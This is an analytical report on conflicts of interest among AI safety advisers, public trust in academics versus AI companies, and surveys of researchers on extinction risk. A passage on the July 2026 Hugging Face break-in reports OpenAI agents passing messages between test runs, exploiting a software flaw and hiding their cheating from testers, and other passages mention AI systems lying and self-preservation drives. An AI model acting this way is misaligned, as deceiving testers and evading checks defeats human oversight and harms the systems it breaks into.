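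This makes practical sense, but it also means that the minister who appointed Bengio had more or less chosen the contractor too. The money was for work on the report and was not a fee to him. The department confirmed in its notice that officials had assessed conflicts of interest. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary of it. A minister replied that the law required only confirmation that officials had done one. The public therefore doesn't know whether they considered anything beyond the contract.

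The grant to LawZero is a harder case because Bengio was advising the fund that paid it. The UK AI Security Institute says its advisers will "guide the direction and research focus" of the Alignment Project. LawZero asked for money to develop what it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose which projects to fund. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The process it describes does not include the advisory board. According to Kahl, a minister told the Lords in October 2026 that the advisers had no role in choosing individual grants. The minister also said that LawZero would receive up to £697,756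 over 21 months for staff and overheads.

The question in the Lords also asked what interests the advisers had declared and whether any had stepped aside, but the minister did not answer that part. We also don't know whether the advisers helped decide what kinds of research the fund would support. The institute launched the fund and named the board on 30 July 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) shows that it was already answering applicants' questions that day. Any influence the advisers had on the first call must therefore have come before the launch, and the government hasn't said whether it consulted them then.

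Kahl's account matches the official record on the £720,000 contract, the advisory board and the grant to LawZero. He says he is questioning the institutions and not accusing Bengio of anything. The LawZero grant equals about 3% of the $30 million the organisation had raised by its launch, so Bengio had little to gain by distorting a research programme to get it.

The fund could still easily have told the public more. Its website introduces Bengio as a professor and the scientific director of Mila but leaves out LawZero, which the United Nations mentions in its own short description of him. The website introduces Zico Kolter as head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported in July 2025 that Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI has since contributed £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, about a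 fifth.

The government was more open about a similar conflict of interest when Parliament pressed it. Matt Clifford, an investor who had advised the prime minister on AI, was chairing ARIA, the government's research funding agency and a backer of the Alignment Project, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. In a letter to the Commons science committee, the science minister McDonald (2026) set out the rules that officials had agreed with Clifford, including recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford decided to resign days after the job became public. During the handover, ARIA had to report every fortnight on how it was applying the rules and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic. Clifford's conflict was more serious than Bengio's, because he was joining a company, but the government could easily apply the same rules to a scientific adviser.

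More broadly, Kahl complains that each institution checks only its own decision. Procurement officials examine a contract and grant reviewers examine an application, so nobody has to ask how an expert's posts affect one another. He wants each body, rather than a global supervisor of experts, to consider the other posts that matter to its work. For example, Bengio also chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, another of the Alignment Project's backers.

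It is also harder to tell how much scientists agree when the same people hold several posts. The International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the EU's code of practice all treat loss of control as a serious risk, but Bengio had a leading part in all three. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be, even though dozens of other people worked on each. Kahl notes that one appointment may also lead to another, because the British government cited Bengio's place on a UN advisory board among his credentials when it made him chair of the safety report.

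### Disclosure rules compared

Scientific bodies in other fields have dealt with conflicts of interest for much longer, and Tucker and colleagues compare three of them. The table adds the main AI bodies.

| Body | What it does with experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs | Publishes each expert's disclosure form in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
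| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Keeps individual disclosures confidential; a standing committee reviews them |
| EU AI Act's Scientific Panel | Publishes each member's declaration |
| UN panel on AI | Collects declarations but does not publish them |
| Alignment Project's advisory board | The government has not said what advisers declared |

Bengio sits on both the EU and UN panels, but the public can read only his declaration to the EU. Kahl views the UN more favorably than Tucker's group does, pointing out that it assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary. Both can be right, since the UN may have checked its members carefully without giving outsiders a way to confirm it.

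The climate panel shows that a body can be credible without publishing every conflict-of-interest form. But its member governments jointly decide the rules on these conflicts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and a permanent committee applies them. The UN's AI panel has neither arrangement. Tucker's group doesn't think public declarations would be enough without a committee, because disclosing a conflict doesn't manage it.

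Conflict-of-interest rules that work for medicines are hard to apply to AI. The European Medicines Agency judges one drug at a time, so an expert with a tie to the manufacturer can sit out that decision and take part in the next. A scientific assessment of AI covers the whole field, and a few companies come up in almost every chapter, so an expert with a tie to Google would have to miss most of the work. Experts whose grants depend on loss of control being a serious danger could sit out the chapter on that risk, but the panel would lose some of the people who know most about it.

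Abdalla and Abdalla favour the stricter approach of cutting most financial links between companies and academics instead of merely disclosing them. If that rule covered past ties as well as current ones, it would disqualify at least 47% of the professors they studied.

### What distance costs

Academics who keep away from AI companies usually know less about the companies' models. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work on these models is nearly impossible without access from the companies, which guard them as trade secrets. An academic may therefore have to accept a conflict of interest to do useful research.

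Academics can also depend on companies for computing power. Transformer reports that Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic provide some of the computing resources for the Alignment Project. Researchers with its grants can therefore run their experiments on machines a company supplies even if no company employs them.

On 8 October 2026 Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. A researcher who resigns can criticise a former employer openly, which Hinton did not feel able to do while he worked at Google, and the company loses someone whose presence reassures regulators. But the people left to decide whether to stop a dangerous test will, on average, worry less about safety. Those who leave will also become less informed each month about what the companies are building.

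At the Senate hearing of September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, could criticise the company freely. But Chris Painter of the testing group METR could describe what OpenAI's agents had done because the company had let his group investigate, and a company that disliked the findings could refuse access next time.

To get round this, Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that the law make companies open their systems to academics who have no ties to them. California's SB 53 doesn't do this. The EU AI Act comes closest, because the Commission can appoint members of its Scientific Panel to evaluate a model, whether or not the company would have invited them. A professor can do this without a contract with the company, but only if the Commission asks.

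## Do people trust academics more than AI companies?

In polls that offer the choice, more people usually trust university scientists on AI than trust AI companies. The lead is large among American Democrats and absent among Republicans. There is much less evidence that a warning is more persuasive when a professor gives it, or that politicians listen to the experts their voters trust.

### Whom the public trusts

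Most polls that include scientists ask who should develop AI, and few ask whose advice on its dangers people would believe. The answers could differ, since someone might trust a professor to build a system carefully but not to predict a catastrophe.

In February 2025, pollsters asked 1,170 likely American voters whether they most trusted the government, technology corporations, or "credentialed scientists and researchers" to develop advances in AI. The Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025) gives the results by party.

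| Trusted most to develop AI | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and researchers | 30% | 36% | 49% | 38% |
| Technology corporations | 32% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Government | 7% | 4% | 7% | 6% |
| None of them | 17% | 23% | 13% | 17% |
| Unsure | 15% | 20% | 12% | 16% |

The two-point difference among Republicans is too small to mean anything, because the poll included only about 390 of them. The wording also favours scientists, since "credentialed" is a compliment. Many credentialed AI scientists work for companies, as Yann LeCun did at the time, so the poll measures trust in expertise better than trust in people who are independent of companies.

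The pollster Bryson Gillette separated researchers by employer when it asked 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. University researchers came first, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, according to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives a combined figure of 69% for university researchers, non-profit researchers and international bodies, with companies well behind, so the figure for university researchers alone must be lower. The institute, which published the survey, campaigns on AI risk, so the result suits it.

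Even respondents who wanted companies to keep developing very advanced AI trusted university researchers most, though some of them also trusted AI companies. The companies did best among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what current AI can do. This group trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

One in five respondents trusted nobody on AI. The share was higher among conservatives (29%), Republican women (31%) and people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%). This is awkward for academics who warn about AI, because the people most worried about it are more likely than average to distrust every expert on it.

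The largest international comparison covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Researchers asked them how much confidence they had in various institutions to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. The percentages below show how many people had moderate or high confidence, and come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025).

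| Institution | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations | 78% | 88% |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| National government | 58% | 65% |

People in advanced economies clearly trust universities more than technology companies, but in emerging economies there is hardly any gap. In China, India and Nigeria, more than 90% of people had at least moderate confidence in big technology firms, compared with 46% in New Zealand. These figures make every institution look well trusted because they count "moderate", the middle of a five-point scale, as confidence.

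Academics' lead over companies in the United States may once have been smaller. In June 2018, about half of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and technology companies were only slightly behind, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). But the 2018 respondents rated each group separately, whereas those in the Cicero poll had to pick one, so the two results can't establish a trend.

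### Companies and governments

Many polls on AI don't offer academics as an option, so they show whom people distrust but not whom they would prefer. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

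Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the parties had switched positions, with Democrats more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. The most likely reason is that Trump was in office. In October 2026, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

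Some polls put companies ahead of the government. In Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), 50% of Americans trusted technology companies on AI and 35% trusted the federal government. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust to use AI responsibly, which is the share who trust an institution minus the share who distrust it. AI companies scored -14 and the federal government scored lower. Respondents gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends.

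In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of the American research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI. The options were private firms, the US government, a foreign government, a partnership between governments, a partnership between government and business, no oversight, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular answer (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half wanted a partnership. Universities could take part in such a partnership, but the survey can't show whether respondents wanted them to.

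Public demand for independent checks gives some support to the case for academic advisers. In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the Cicero poll, 44% favoured a closer equivalent to academic advisers, an independent government council to advise elected leaders on AI laws, and 18% opposed it, with almost no difference between the parties. More than a third were unsure, so many voters had probably never thought about it.

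### How academics see the companies

Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts who had presented or published at AI conferences. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The academics were almost exactly as sceptical as the public on this question. Pew did not weight the answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole field, so the results represent only the experts who replied.

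The 21-point gap could mean that working for a company makes people more confident in companies, or that people who distrust companies stay at universities. Pew's survey can't separate these explanations. Either way, a legislator who consults only company experts will hear a more favourable view of the industry than academics would give.

Academics differ from the public in some of their views on AI, though. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate 71 possible effects of AI, such as new jobs or an AI that sees people as a threat. Overall, the academics saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. The professors who warn of catastrophe are therefore not typical of the academics the public says it trusts, at least in their general attitude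 to AI.

### Trust in AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked American adults to rate scientists on a scale from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap was smaller for competence, at 3.65 against 3.91. AI scientists scored worst on avoiding unintended consequences. Respondents seem to think AI scientists are competent but might do harm anyway.

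Walter and colleagues did not ask about university and company scientists separately, so the reputation of AI companies may have lowered the ratings of academics. Opinion about AI scientists is much less partisan than opinion about other scientists, which is an advantage for them. Liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points on their overall rating of AI scientists, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists.

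That could change if the wider dispute about science spreads to AI scientists. The share of Americans with high trust in scientists fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2025, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center. It fell from 54% to 26% among Republicans and from 67% to 50% among Democrats. Americans still trust scientists more than most institutions, including Congress.

### Does the speaker change what people believe?

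Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment that tested whether the speaker matters by showing people the same warning and changing only the name attached to it. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds reading a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants rated how credible it was, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading it.

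Zhang published the data in June 2026 without reporting an effect size. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The results might also not apply in the West, because the Chinese public trusts technology companies much more than Western publics do.

An online experiment found that negative messages about AI's effect on the environment raised support for regulation and positive ones lowered it, but it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The experiment did not include a company spokesperson, who would have been the most relevant comparison here because a journalist has no obvious financial interest in the answer.

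The subject of a warning also seems to matter. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Academics may therefore find it hard to rouse the public about extinction, although a message can fail to mobilise people who already agree with it. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

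People can change their minds after hearing a longer argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers 89 people gave to the same questions before and after a talk and discussion on extinction risk at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and heard no alternative speaker, so the change could have come from the arguments, the setting or the speaker's reputation.

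Speaking out can also change how people see a scientist's politics and credibility, according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, a 2018 study that was not about AI. Trust in professors as a group may therefore not carry over to a professor who campaigns. Polls measure trust in the group, and the same study cites earlier research showing that Americans struggle to name a living scientist.

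### Trust in science and views of AI

People who trust science more tend to like AI more. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and grouped them by how much authority they gave science. For risks and benefits, the table shows the share who chose one of the top two of five answers.

| Authority given to science | Support research involving AI | AI will be highly beneficial for society | AI will be highly risky for society |
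|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 18% | 53% |
| Moderate | 59% | 22% | 44% |
| High | 75% | 37% | 48% |

Respondents who gave science high authority were twice as likely as those who gave it low authority to expect large benefits, but only slightly less likely to expect large risks. Part of the link with benefits comes from the measure itself, because one of its three components is confidence that science and technology are good for society.

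Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that general trust in science was associated with how concerned 1,330 Americans were about AI. They also describe a 2023 study in which people who trusted scientists to develop AI responsibly were more supportive of AI. Trust in scientists thus usually goes with support for their work, which doesn't help a scientist who wants to slow that work down.

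Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that Americans who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These findings are correlations, and people who already like AI may trust the companies for that reason.

### Whom policymakers consult

The main public evidence of whom politicians rely on is their lists of witnesses and advisers, since polls of the public don't measure this. These lists vary with who is in power. President Trump's science council, for example, has far fewer academics than President Biden's had.

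Such lists are an imperfect measure of influence. A senator may invite a professor to endorse a decision the senator has already made, or take a company lobbyist's advice without leaving any record. Interviews with legislators and their staff could reveal more, although they may be reluctant to admit how much they rely on lobbyists.

Politicians also have reasons to ignore which group the public trusts more. They need the companies' inside knowledge whether or not voters trust the companies, and they may prefer experts who already agree with them. Republican politicians have less reason than Democrats to prefer scientists, because their voters are split between scientists and companies.

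Voters' trust in academics also puts little pressure on politicians unless it affects how people vote. In the Cicero poll, 57% wanted more regulation of AI and 7% wanted less, but Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI. Most people don't hear from academics directly. Bryson Gillette's respondents got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators, so other people decide which professors and which parts of their arguments reach them.

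Public trust in academics can still make them useful to a politician defending a decision, as California's working group was to Governor Newsom when he signed SB 53.

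## Do other machine learning researchers accept the warnings?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they usually put the chance at 5% or 10% and disagree about whether to slow development down. Some well-known computer scientists reject the warnings. They argue that today's systems are too limited to be dangerous, that nobody can calculate the odds of extinction, and that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms and helps large companies. The events of 2026 have weakened the first argument the most.

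### The survey of 2,778 authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In October 2023 it emailed everyone it could trace who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered $50 for a reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people answered, about 15% of those who received the email.

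The survey asked about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 58%, including nearly half of the optimists, saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

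About 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research more. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current pace, 38% chose faster and 27% chose no change. The survey therefore gives much more support to academics who ask for more safety research than to those who asked for a pause that year.

### Why the wording changes the answer

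Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

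The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction, so the probability in the second row can't be higher than in the first, yet the median is twice as high. Naming a cause probably makes extinction easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

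All three questions count severe disempowerment along with extinction, and some respondents may have thought mainly of disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". Those headlines left out disempowerment.

The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025). Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training in mathematics might protect them from some of this effect,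 but their survey used only percentages, so it could not test this.

Predicted dates depend just as much on how the question is asked. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap of about 70 years. It seems safest to read the 5% as "unlikely, but worth worrying about", since the number depends so much on the question.

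### Who did not reply

A reader who commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had not opened the survey. If so, their absence would be enough to change the result, since 85% of those contacted did not respond.

Grace (2025), in *Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, answers that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of machines smarter than people, and who therefore had little reason to take part to raise an alarm.

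These checks make it unlikely that campaigners produced the result, but they can't show what the 85% who didn't reply think. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were about 69% as likely as average to reply, and those in industry 61% as likely, so the survey is weaker evidence about the most eminent scientists and company staff.

A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. Before the Harvard talk on extinction risk in March 2026, attendees gave a median estimate of 50% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to the changed question, which asked about AI development that continued "unimpeded". Two years of progress in AI may also have raised the figure.

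### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Severin Field, then a fellow of a Cambridge programme on AI safety, surveyed experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, two-thirds of them from academics. He asked respondents whether they agreed with statements he had drawn from interviews with researchers.

| Statement | Agreed |
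|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
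| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that does science better than the best human scientists. At least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. These views are consistent, but headlines that divide the field into believers and deniers leave out people who hold both.

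Field found that the answers tended to cluster into two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea in safety research that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

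Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be partly true, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. The cause could also run the other way, since people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it. Field gave respondents short passages to read, including one by Russell, which barely changed anyone's opinion. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the programme that funded the survey, and they were less familiar than the others with some standard machine learning concepts.

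In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Roughly three-quarters thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety controls existed.

### Universities and companies

University and company researchers gave the same 5% median in the 2023 survey. They differ more on whether AI could soon automate AI research, which might make progress much faster and harder to control.

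For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were at universities, including only three professors. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This result can't be used as an estimate for the whole field, because the interviewers invited 182 people, looked for researchers who had written about self-improving AI, and found others through personal contacts.

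Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while university researchers more often expected obstacles that would need new ideas. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes a field, because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the split. Company staff described watching arguments about the limits of AI fail one after another. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate. Some company staff admitted that believers tend to leave universities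 for companies.

Professors have professional reasons to doubt the warnings, just as company staff have reasons to believe them, so academic scepticism is not a neutral starting point. Company staff are better placed to judge what models can already do, but neither group has any data on what models will do in five years.

Opinion seems to have moved towards the warners since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% had preferred slower progress. The surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a year of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems probably had some effect.

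### Are current systems too limited to be dangerous?

Yann LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, according to Field. He gave his reasons in an October 2024 interview with the Wall Street Journal. He said a house cat has a model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and that today's leading AI systems lack all of these. He believes that systems that learn to predict words will not reach human-level intelligence however large they get, and that fears of them threatening humanity are therefore nonsense.

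Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in the New York Times in 2019 that she doubted a machine could be intelligent enough to outwit everyone yet lack the common sense to understand what people meant by a badly worded goal. Stories in which a superintelligent machine destroys people while pursuing such a goal depend on that combination.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is awkward for both. OpenAI's agents passed messages between separate test runs, which partly made up for any lack of lasting memory. They planned well enough to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. They also tried to hide their cheating, which suggests they understood what the testers wanted. Mitchell may be right that a very capable system would understand its instructions, but it could still pursue something else if its training rewarded that.

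People did stop the agents, and a break-in is far less serious than extinction. LeCun could also reply that he was talking about human-level intelligence, which language models may still never reach. But his argument reassured people partly because it implied that AI wouldn't be dangerous until someone built a new kind, and in 2026 the existing kind did real damage.

Sceptics' forecasts of what AI can do have also proved inaccurate. The field as a whole has revised its forecasts too. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and the next year's respondents moved that date to 2047.

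The most careful sceptics now accept much of this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check, on which AI is improving rapidly, and open-ended tasks, on which it is not. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If they are right, AI that improves itself without people may be further off than many company researchers think.

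This distinction is useful, but it is little reassurance about the risks that materialised in 2026, because an AI system can do a lot of harm without being able to write a good research paper. It is easy to check whether a hacking attempt has worked, so Kapoor and colleagues would expect hacking to be among the skills that improve fastest.

### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in July 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but there has never been anything like extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is to rely on personal judgement. Forecasters with good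 records can be worth listening to, but those records come from events that happen often, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting events that happen once or never.

They also argued, on political grounds, that a government owes people a reason they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that a number based on someone's intuition is not such a reason.

The wording experiments support the critics. If the same question can produce an answer of 5% or 1 in 15 million depending on how it is worded, a law should not rely on the answer. The UN panel also found no reliable estimate of the risk.

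Grace replies that many people had assumed nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this was wrong, whatever the exact number. She also points out that governments have to guess anyway. A decision to leave AI alone rests on a guess that the danger is small, so refusing to state a probability only hides that guess.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than they appear to. Uncertainty about a risk doesn't make it small, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't show that this one is. Governments can act without a numerical estimate, for example by requiring companies to report incidents. Some recent warnings don't give one. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human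 extinction warning*. Such a warning reflects the evidence more honestly than a percentage would, but it is harder to prove wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own view of the future faces the same objection. In April 2025 they argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and that people should not think of it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. This is also a forecast, based on how slowly organisations adopted earlier technologies, which did not pursue goals of their own. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on a forum in 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but this is not an argument against its claims. The better reply is that steam engines and power stations never lied to their operators, whereas Daniel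 Kokotajlo, whom Prospect sets against Narayanan and Kapoor, believes researchers have already caught AI systems lying.

The dispute affects which precautions people favour. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the companies' most confident executives and some of their fiercest critics both assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. People who believe this will concentrate on slowing AI down, while those who expect slow-moving institutions to limit its effects will put more effort into protecting hospitals, banks and power grids from whatever AI does. Kapoor and colleagues want to make this protection, which they call resilience, central. Many people on both sides could support it, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus also gave it more weight.

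### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, responded to the 2023 pause letter nine days after the date on it. With two co-authors from an earlier paper on language models, they wrote that the letter focused on imaginary future dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability for the companies that build and use AI.

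In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru also traced the idea of AGI partly to eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites that paper among several that challenge the motives behind claims about AGI and their scientific standing. A respondent to Field's survey wrote more bluntly that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

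One version of this argument holds that worrying about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made people more concerned about extinction, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. Researchers also seem able to worry about both. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 73% said the same of authoritarian governments using AI to control people, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality.

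The other version concerns money and political time, which really are limited. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy and copyright in 2026, and the EU's code of practice moved discrimination out of the list of risks that every company must assess. Both decisions came from the belief that frontier AI needed special attention, so Gebru and Bender have some evidence for this part of their case. This doesn't mean the attention was misplaced, because the same documents covered the kind of hacking that happened a few months later.

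Hacking by AI agents also makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones. It was hypothetical when Gebru and Bender wrote, and it is now a real harm for which companies are responsible. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson update Gebru and Bender's argument for 2026 in their complaint about the UN panel, which is that talk of rogue agents lets OpenAI off too lightly. Their version is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to believe that the danger is imaginary.

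### Do the warnings serve large companies?

Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. He said lobbyists were using those fears to argue for laws that would damage the open-source community. A licence costs OpenAI little but may be too expensive for a university or a start-up.

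Others have seen commercial motives too. Schneier on Security (2023) described the debate on AI risk as a contest between factions, some motivated by business revenue and others by national security. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. This portrayal would help discourage governments from stopping them.

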